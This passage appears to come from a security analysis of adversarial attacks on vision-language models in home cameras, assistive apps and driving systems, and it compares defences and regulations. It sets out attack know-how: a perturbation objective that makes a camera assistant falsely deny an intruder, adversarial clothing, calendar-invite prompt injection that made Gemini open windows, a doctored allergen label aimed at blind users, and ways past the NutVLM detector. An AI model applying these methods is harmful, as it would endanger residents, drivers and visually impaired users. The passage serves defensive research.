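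A missed detection may be enough to help an intruder. For example, one of Google's sample automations alerts the household if the outdoor camera spots a person. If the system misses the person, the household gets no alert. A false detection could also help an intruder, for instance by starting an automation that turns a camera off, but only if the owner had set up such an automation and the intruder knew about it.

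Google gives mixed advice on how far to trust these features. Its *Gemini for Home* recommends searching recorded video for "getting critical information fast". But according to techyes' *Google home gemini ai camera automations*, Google says cameras need a moment to process what they see and advises against using the new camera automations for security and safety.

A manipulated assistant can operate devices in a home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in emails and calendar invitations that made Gemini open windows and switch on a boiler. They used text, not altered images. Google has since required more confirmations for sensitive actions.

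### "Is anyone at the back door?"

Suppose a man is standing at the back door at night. A resident hears a noise and asks the bedside speaker whether anyone is there, and the assistant answers "no".

A white-box attack is possible only if the system uses a model whose weights the attacker can get. Gemini's weights are not public, but a camera maker could reasonably choose an open model. In *OpenHome*, Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on home camera clips for Wyze, which sells home cameras. On questions about what is visible, the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 65.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0%.

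The model would probably receive a clip, not a single picture. Writing v₁ to vₙ for the frames, Q for the question and δ for one change added to every frame, the attacker looks for

min_δ [ z(yes) − z(no) ], with both logits computed from (v₁ + δ, …, vₙ + δ, Q)

and with no pixel value in δ larger than the cap. This is the logit margin from NVIDIA's "stop" and "go" demonstration, applied to a clip. The *OpenHome* tests used one frame per second and clips that lasted 19.2 seconds on average, so the same δ would have to work on about 19 frames together.

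This would probably succeed on an open model, because white-box attacks in the denial test described earlier almost always made open VLMs deny that a visible object was there. However, that test used single photographs, not night-time clips from a camera above a door.

| Step | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | How a car differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the change | The model's parameters and the camera's view | A suitable computer | The view keeps changing |
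| Get it into the picture | How the video reaches the model | The video feed, or something in the scene | The change has to work at many distances |
| Wait for the question | Its likely wordings | Nothing | The software may always ask the same question |
| Obtain the answer "no" | Which cameras and older clips the assistant checks | Those pictures too | The model answers several times a second |
| Benefit from the answer | Who hears it, or which automations depend on it | Nothing | The car may act before anyone reads it |

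The fixed camera makes δ easier to compute. An attacker with a few days of footage knows almost every pixel of the background and can prepare δ in advance. Only the person, the light and the weather will be different. The shared noise in the ADvLM attack had to work on a road scene that kept changing.

But a fixed camera also makes it easier to replay old video, a simpler attack that anyone who controls a car's feed could use too. A replayed clip of the empty garden would deceive both the model and a resident who opened the video, while the adversarial clip would deceive only the model.

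The wording of the question is a smaller obstacle for the attacker here than at a traffic light. An attack like *Attention Hijacking*, by Wang and colleagues, forces the same response to many questions. A burglar would want the answer "no" whether the resident asks "Is anyone at the back door?", "Did somebody come into the garden?" or "Is the gate open?" The attack fails for "Is the back door locked?", because "no" would alert the resident. A product may also add its own instructions to the question, and the attacker would have to guess these or find an image that works regardless.

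An attacker targeting Google's or Amazon's closed models has to rely on transfer. Transfer would be easier if the product shared an image encoder with a public model, as Zini and colleagues point out, but the attacker would first have to find out whether it does.

The burglar can prepare for days but doesn't know when the resident will ask, so the change has to stay in the feed throughout the visit. The resident has time to ask again, turn on a light or open the live video, whereas a driver at 50 km/h has only a second or two. Whether the resident sees the burglar may depend on the device, because Google's speakers give only a spoken description, while its smart displays also show video clips.

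### Tests on surveillance video and clothing

No published study appears to have tested white-box, targeted attacks with altered images on a commercial home camera or assistant. The nearest experiment is in *FrameShield* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that detect unusual events in video. For comparison, it attacks Holmes-VAU, a research model that combines an image encoder with a small language model.

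The attack used 12 frames from each video and a prompt asking which anomalies the video contained. The target answer was "There is no abnormal event; everything goes normal" for videos with an anomaly, and a report of an accident between two cars for videos without one. The false reassurance is the same kind of error as a false "no" about the back door. A whole sentence is probably harder to force than one word. But the experiment altered recorded frames digitally, and it did not involve a home product or a person relying on the answer.

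*CAVALRY-V* (2025) also attacks models that answer questions about videos. In one example, the model mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but still described non-Newtonian fluids correctly, because it could answer from what it had learned in training. A model can't answer the back-door question that way, since only the camera can show whether someone is there tonight.

A burglar without access to the camera feed could wear clothes printed with an adversarial pattern. In *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), printed clothes hid their wearers from YOLOv2, an object detector, in up to 100% of cases when they stood still and 77% when they moved. The digital version succeeded in 86.56% of cases. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025), Zhou, Chan and colleagues designed shirts, trousers and hats to evade detection throughout a walk. They used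 expectation over transformation (EOT) to allow for moving cloth, changing light and several camera angles, and report that the printed garments reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors.

These garments target detectors, not VQA models, but they can still affect an assistant's answers because home cameras often start recording only when they detect an event. If the clothing prevents detection, there may be no clip for the assistant to search in the morning, and it will answer "no" when asked whether anyone was there, without any attack on the VLM. If the user asks about the live view, the VLM receives the current picture, so the VLM itself has to overlook the man. Many cameras also switch to infrared at night, when a burglar most needs the pattern to work. Colours that differ by day can look alike in infrared, so a printed pattern may lose its effect.

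### Ordinary mistakes on home footage

A model can also give a false "no" without an attacker. The *OpenHome* benchmark contains 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 clips from Wyze's user forum. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the models.

| Model | Recognising people, animals or objects | Counting | Noticing a change | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.5% | 66.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% |
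| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5% | 46.1% | 75.1% | 63.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 55.3% | 46.5% | 77.1% | 57.9% |

Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score of all 32 models. Guessing would score about 25%, as each question has four options.

These figures don't measure how often a model would overlook a man at the door. The benchmark uses deliberately difficult footage and wrong options that differ from the correct one in a single detail. Each model also received frames shrunk to about 596 by 335 pixels and ran at its lowest level of reasoning. Google upgraded its home assistant to Gemini 3.1 in May, but the release notes don't make clear whether its camera features use the Pro model in the table.

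These mistakes make an attack harder to detect, because a resident who has heard the assistant miscount the dogs will probably blame a false "no" on the same weakness. Researchers who test an attack on home footage have to separate its effect from such errors by asking the same questions about the original clip and a copy with random noise of equal size. They could do this with an open model and *OpenHome* clips in which a person is clearly visible.

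### Users who cannot see the picture

Xu and colleagues also mention assistive systems, which let visually impaired people ask about the scene around them. Unlike a sighted resident, a blind user cannot check the answer by opening the video.

VizWiz, one of the datasets used to test QAVA, consists of photographs and questions from blind people. InstructBLIP, an older model, scored so low on it even without an attack that its answers to such questions would have been unreliable.

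When blind people photograph their own surroundings, an attacker needs access to the phone or the app, or has to change the scene itself. The attack is much easier if the picture comes from someone else. A seller could faintly alter the photograph of a food label so that an assistant answers "no" to "Does this contain nuts?" A blind customer cannot see the picture to check the answer. Sighted customers and the shop's staff would still read the correct label, so they would not notice the deception, as they might with a crude forgery.

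A low probability might make people distrust a false answer, as Xu and colleagues note, but only if the system reports the probability. An assistant that only says "no" sounds the same whether the model barely favored "no" over "yes" or was nearly certain. Taking another photograph can expose a change to a single image file, but a customer who has only the seller's picture can't take one.

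## Defences and safety rules

When users cannot check an answer, protection has to come from the model or the system around it. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences into those that retrain the model before use, those that adjust its parameters during use, and those that leave them unchanged.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss on the correct answers small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even on the worst image an attacker could make. With θ for the parameters, x for the image, Q for the question and y for the correct answer, the developer solves

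min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ; x + δ, Q, y) ], with no value in δ larger than ε

E is the average over the training examples. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimum outside represents training. For each example, the developer runs a few steps of PGD to raise the loss, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. Each update changes the model, so the developer has to compute new attacks throughout training.

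Nobody can find the exact maximum of the loss for a large network, so the model learns to resist the images that a few PGD steps reach. A better search may still find others that fool it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training, with its extra steps, often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

### Robust CLIP

Hardening only the image encoder takes less compute. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) does this for CLIP's image encoder, which both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify attacked photographs correctly. This distorted the encoder's output, so a language model trained on the original output gave worse answers.

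Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, uses the original encoder φ₀ as the teacher of a new one, φ. For each image x, the loss is

L(φ, x) = max_z ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², with no pixel value of z further than ε from x

The new encoder has to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original encoder gives the clean one. The clean image is one of the permitted values of z, so a small loss also keeps the features of ordinary photographs close to those from the original encoder. A developer can therefore swap the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest. The training needs no labels or questions, and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

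The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs. The caps are on the 0–255 scale.

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Attack, cap of 2 | Attack, cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 2 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

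FARE trained at 4 lowers ordinary accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. The loss is larger on questions about text in pictures, where accuracy fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, which matters for a model that has to read road signs. The protection is also partial, since an attack with a cap of 4 still made more than half of the correct answers wrong.

The results against targeted attacks look much better. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make a model output six sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, using 25 images for each sentence. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder, and none succeeded against FARE trained at 4, at either cap. They conclude that such attacks on users are no longer possible.

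That conclusion is too strong for the traffic-light case. "Red" is a single plausible word, much closer to the correct answer than a sentence about stocks is to a picture of a train. The accuracy figures show that attacks could still cause many wrong answers, though not how often an attacker could choose which one. The conclusion also depends on the cap. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that targeted attacks against FARE largely succeed again at a cap of 8.

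### Newer training methods

Malik and colleagues dropped FARE's requirement that the new features stay close to CLIP's. They took an encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially from scratch on web images and captions, and retrained LLaVA to work with it. In a second version, they also trained the rest of the VLM with the min-max objective, using three PGD steps and a cap of 4, while keeping the encoder fixed. The table gives average accuracy on four VQA datasets, with attacks capped at 8.

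| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Unaltered images | Single attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP encoder | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pre-trained encoder | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Same encoder, rest of the VLM also trained | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The new encoder is the same size as the original, so size doesn't explain the gain, though its training data differed. The order of training also matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, accuracy fell to 36.5% on unaltered images and still fell to zero under the combined attack. Wang and colleagues report a similar collapse in *Double Visual Defense*. A plausible reason is that the language model cannot learn to correct features that an attacker can change almost arbitrarily.

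Even the best version loses nearly 40% of its accuracy under the combined attack. It suppressed targeted attacks at a cap of 8, where FARE failed, but that test covered only 25 images with three target captions each. The targets were again captions rather than short answers to a question.

*Double Visual Defense* also trained a CLIP-style encoder adversarially from the start. Used as an image classifier, it kept 60.0% accuracy at a cap of 4, against 35.4% for FARE, and was more accurate on clean images too. The comparison is uneven because the new encoder is larger and was trained on far more data. Attacks on the VLM built with it sometimes produced legible writing in the image. An attack that needs such writing is easier to catch, but the roadside signs in *CHAI* worked even though anyone could read them.

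Fine-tuning still takes less compute. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a loss term like FARE's and adds a second one, which pulls an attacked image's features towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. The paper reports higher accuracy than FARE on attacked VQA images. The captions should help with questions about an object's colour or state only if they mention it, and a caption such as "a busy street" doesn't mention the traffic light.

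### NutVLM, a defence for driving models

Retraining a large driving model is expensive, so *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and tries to repair the input instead. It first checks whether a picture is clean, contains a patch or has been faintly altered all over.

Its detector divides the picture into blocks and tries to reconstruct each one. Unfamiliar patterns reconstruct badly, so a large error suggests tampering. The detector uses the size of the error, M, and a measure of how concentrated it is:

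C′ = C · (1 − H)^0.8

C is the share of the error in the largest connected group of suspicious blocks. H is the entropy of the errors, scaled from 0 to 1, and is close to 1 when the errors are spread evenly. A sticker might have C = 0.6 and H = 0.5, which gives C′ = 0.34. Faint noise with C = 0.05 and H = 0.98 gives C′ = 0.002.

The system then follows these rules:

1. If M is above 0.2 or C′ is above 0.03, treat the picture as attacked.
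2. If an attacked picture has C′ above 0.02, assume a patch and paint the suspicious area grey.
3. Otherwise, assume a faint change to the whole picture and consider correcting the question.

For the third case, the system uses CLIP to compare the picture with the question. If the cosine similarity is below 0.2, three gradient steps move the question's vector closer to the picture's, with a penalty for distance from the original. The system converts the result into the nearest tokens and adds them to the question. The example in the paper consists mostly of word fragments and exclamation marks.

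This correction moves the question towards the *altered* picture, because the system has no clean one. If the attack has already moved CLIP's representation of the picture towards "the light is green", the correction may reinforce the false answer. CAD, the black-box driving attack described earlier, shifts CLIP's representation in this way.

CAD was also the main attack in the tests, under the name CADA. The table gives Dolphins' scores at increasing attack strengths, where level 0 means no attack. The attacks in the first two tests change the whole picture, while those in the third use patches. The scores combine several measures of answer quality, except in the patch test, where another language model graded the answers.

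| Test | Defence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All driving questions | None | 45.0 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 40.9 |
| All driving questions | NutVLM | 46.8 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
| Traffic lights only | None | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 63.7 | 59.0 |
| Traffic lights only | NutVLM | 63.2 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 | 54.8 |
| Traffic signs with patches | None | 55.6 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
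| Traffic signs with patches | NutVLM | 56.1 | 58.8 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

In tests with changes to the whole picture, NutVLM raised Dolphins' score by 1.8 points without an attack and by an average of 0.9 points with one. From level 0 to level 4, the defended model lost 5.1 points and the undefended model lost 4.2. The defence therefore seems to improve Dolphins' answers slightly without making them more resistant to attack. On traffic lights, the defended model scored 4.3 points lower than the undefended one at the highest level.

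The patch results are more convincing. NutVLM gained half a point without an attack and an average of 4.7 points under attack. Peng and colleagues' headline improvement of 4.89% equals the sum of the average gains in the two kinds of test, 1.06 and 3.83 points. This sum has no clear meaning because the tests use different scores.

The evidence for correcting the question is even weaker. In a comparison with masking the suspicious areas, correction averages 44.99 and masking 44.80. But that comparison lists correction at 46.83 for both level 0 and level 1, while the main results list 45.71 for level 1. Using 45.71 lowers correction's average to 44.77, slightly below masking's.

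Peng and colleagues also tried the fast gradient sign method, PGD and four other published attacks. Undefended Dolphins scored higher under three of these than on clean images, so those three barely tested the defence. PGD lowered the score from 45.0 to 40.3, and NutVLM raised it to 45.9.

The paper calls CADA "adaptive" in the sense that it is designed for driving systems. CADA was published a year before NutVLM, so it could not have been designed with NutVLM in mind. Peng and colleagues report no attack designed to beat their own defence.

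Such an attacker could include the reconstruction error in the attack's objective, because the error comes from a neural network, and keep both M and C′ below their thresholds. The attacker could also use the defence against the driver, since a conspicuous pattern over a real red lamp might lead the system to paint the lamp grey.

Processing speed is a further obstacle. On the researchers' computer, Dolphins processed 0.46 frames per second without the question correction and 0.44 with it. At either rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 30 metres between answers.

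### Why the choice of attack matters

Suppose D is a step that cleans up the image before the model f answers. An attack made without knowledge of the defence raises

L(f(x + δ, Q), y)

but the researchers then test it on f(D(x + δ), Q). The attacker has solved a different problem from the one that the test sets. An adaptive attack raises the loss on the system that actually gives the answer:

L(f(D(x + δ), Q), y)

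If the first attack fails, D may have removed a weakness in the model or only stopped this particular δ from working. Running the second attack is the only way to find out which. Defensive distillation looked strong until Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2016, because no one had run such a test on it.

An attack can also be too weak even when it targets the right system. In Malik and colleagues' table, FARE's accuracy was 25.9% under the single attack and 14.2% under the combined attack, which tries several reference answers and then attacks the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic. Schlarmann and colleagues found that a targeted attack with 500 steps was much less successful than one with 10,000.

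Adversarial training adds no separate step that an attack could overlook, so an ordinary white-box attack already computes the gradient through the whole defence. Robustness results for adversarial training are therefore easier to trust than those for a filter, provided the attack runs long enough.

### Transforming the image

JPEG compression, smoothing and reducing the number of colours can all disrupt an attacker's finely tuned change to an image, but they can also remove detail that the model needs. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, all six alternative defences, most of which alter the image, lowered Dolphins' score at level 4 by 0.1 to 6.7 points compared with no defence. JPEG compression also lowered the score on clean images by 1.8 points.

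An attacker who knows the transformation can include it in the gradient calculation. Rounding steps have no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace them with a smooth approximation when calculating the next change. If the transformation is random, the attacker can use expectation over transformation.

In Malik and colleagues' tests on LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, random noise raised accuracy under attack from nearly zero to about the level of the adversarially trained models, even when the attack averaged over noisy copies. They explain this with measurements of the image features, which noise moved much more for attacked images than for clean ones. The features of attacked images moved mostly back towards those of the clean version, and the cosine similarity between them rose from 0.53 to 0.71.

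However, Malik and colleagues say that the noise does not help against an attacker who fully knows the defence. Their attacker has the model's weights and gradients but does not know exactly what happens to the image before the model receives it, so they call the noise a "black-box" defence. This attacker is weaker than a white-box attacker in the usual sense.

Research on CLIP supports the same conclusion. One recent defence, the test-time counterattack, changes the attacked image again to move its features away from where the attacker left them. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that this gives limited protection against 100 steps of PGD. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences of this general kind weaken sharply as attacks get stronger, and *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) acknowledges that attacks designed to get around them still work. However,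 *ATAC* (2025) claims some robustness against adaptive attacks. All four papers propose their own defences. They concentrate on CLIP as a classifier, so the results may not carry over to a VLM that answers questions.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise but comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system asks the model the same question about many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. For a traffic light, the developer could limit the answers to "red", "yellow", "green" and "other".

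Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model answers "green" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

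If pixel values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. In a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker limited to this radius could change one pixel value by 148 out of 255, or all 150,528 values by only 0.38 each, which is less than one step in an 8-bit file. A cap of 8 out of 255 on each value allows changes up to 21 times as long as the radius.

The guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who knows the method, but only if the change stays within the radius. Outside the radius, a white-box attacker can average gradients over noisy copies and look for a change that alters the majority answer. Repainting the lamp also falls outside the radius, as it should, because it changes the correct answer. A poster beside the road falls outside it too. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so if the model wrongly answers "green" for the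 unaltered picture, smoothing certifies that wrong answer.

It also takes many runs of the model, because p must be estimated. If the model answers "green" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. At Dolphins' 0.46 frames per second, those runs would take 36 minutes. With 100 copies, the radius shrinks to 0.38 and the wait to under four minutes, which is still too slow for driving but might be acceptable for an insurance claim.

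### Checking for contradictions

A system could ask "What color is the traffic light?" and "Is the light green?" and refuse to act if the answers conflict. This would catch some attacks built for a single question. However, an attacker who knows the questions can optimize the picture to produce consistent false answers to all of them, and Jang and colleagues' method works without advance knowledge of the questions. Choosing the wording at random after the picture arrives makes the attacker's task harder, but each extra question requires another run of the model.

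Other detectors check for less obvious contradictions. Peng and colleagues mention PIP, which examines the model's attention when it receives an irrelevant question, and MirrorCheck, which generates a picture from the model's output and checks whether its meaning matches the input picture. They consider MirrorCheck too slow for driving and say that detectors like PIP interrupt the service because they only reject pictures. An attacker with access to the detector can try to force the false answer and lower the detector's alarm score at the same time.

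Comparing frames helps when errors are brief or independent, as in the 22-frame example, but an attack designed to work throughout the approach to the light can produce the same error in every frame. Checking the order of colours adds a little protection, because a change from green to red without yellow is suspicious in most countries, but this check would miss a steady false "green".

A second camera would expose a change made only to the first camera's feed, but both cameras would record a poster placed in the scene. Radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light, cannot normally tell a red lamp from a green one, but they can detect a car crossing the junction, which is reason enough not to proceed. To defeat this check, an attacker has to deceive two kinds of sensor at once or wait until there is nothing for the second one to detect.

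### Safeguards outside the model

After showing that its attack could make the model answer "eject", NVIDIA advised developers to check inputs and outputs and to add guardrails and safety control systems. The simplest output check accepts only "stop" and "go". It blocks "eject" but not a false "go", which is more dangerous.

If the system enforces the two-answer restriction by rejecting "eject" and recording an error, someone may discover the attack. If it instead makes the model choose the likelier of the two permitted answers, the car gets a usable answer, but the sign of tampering is lost. A forced choice also makes the attack easier, because the attacker only has to make the false answer likelier than one other.

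A separate traffic-light detector can check the VLM's answer about the colour. Suppose an attack fools the VLM in 95% of frames and the detector in 20%, and the car proceeds only if both report green. Both are wrong in between 15% and 20% of frames, depending on how often their errors coincide, so most of the protection comes from the detector. A white-box attacker will target both models, and the detector's 20% error rate may then rise sharply, particularly if the two models share an image encoder. The rule also makes the car stop unnecessarily whenever either model wrongly reports red.

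A car can use a map to check where traffic lights should be and detect a false one on a poster, but the map doesn't contain a light's current colour. Some junctions broadcast the colour by radio, and an attacker can't falsify that message by changing the camera image. The car has to verify that the message is genuine and current, and it still needs the camera at junctions that don't broadcast the colour.

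All these checks need a rule for what to do when results disagree. For a car approaching a junction, the safe choice is usually to slow down and stop before the line. If it can no longer stop in time, braking hard may leave it in the path of crossing traffic, so the fallback has to depend on speed and position. An attacker can exploit any such rule to make cars stop for no reason, though that is usually the less serious error. The choice is easier for a home assistant, which can say it isn't sure and show the resident the live picture.

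### What the rules require

As of late 2026, the three most relevant texts are a UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, an international specification on AI in vehicles, and the EU's AI Act. None sets a maximum attack success rate or a perturbation budget that a VQA model must withstand.

UN Regulation No. 155 binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it, which include the EU member states but not the United States. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity. Before a vehicle type is approved, the manufacturer must assess the risks to it, deal with them, and test the security measures. Afterwards it must monitor for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year.

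Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every assessment has to consider. They include forged messages sent to the vehicle and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The list does not name adversarial images, but manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and a published attack on a model that helps to drive the car seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a printed sign does, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sign leaves every component working as designed.

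ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers errors of this second kind more directly. It deals with the risk that an AI component causes unsafe behaviour because its output isn't good enough, even if nothing is broken. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, choose suitable data, limit the effect of errors through the design of the whole system, and assemble evidence that the result is safe. A traffic-light detector that can overrule a VLM is one such design measure. Companies follow the specification voluntarily unless a contract or regulation requires it. Deliberate attacks are covered mainly by a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

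Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the three texts that mentions "adversarial examples", which it describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to such inputs. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

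The postponement makes little difference for cars. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws, and Article 15 is not among them. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend those laws to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts further vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has no direct duty under Article 15 to protect a type-approved car's VLM from adversarial images, although future vehicle rules may create one.

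The AI that runs the junction may face stricter rules than the AI in the car. The Act lists safety components in road traffic management as high-risk, so Article 15 will apply to them directly. The list does not include answering a resident's questions about a home camera.
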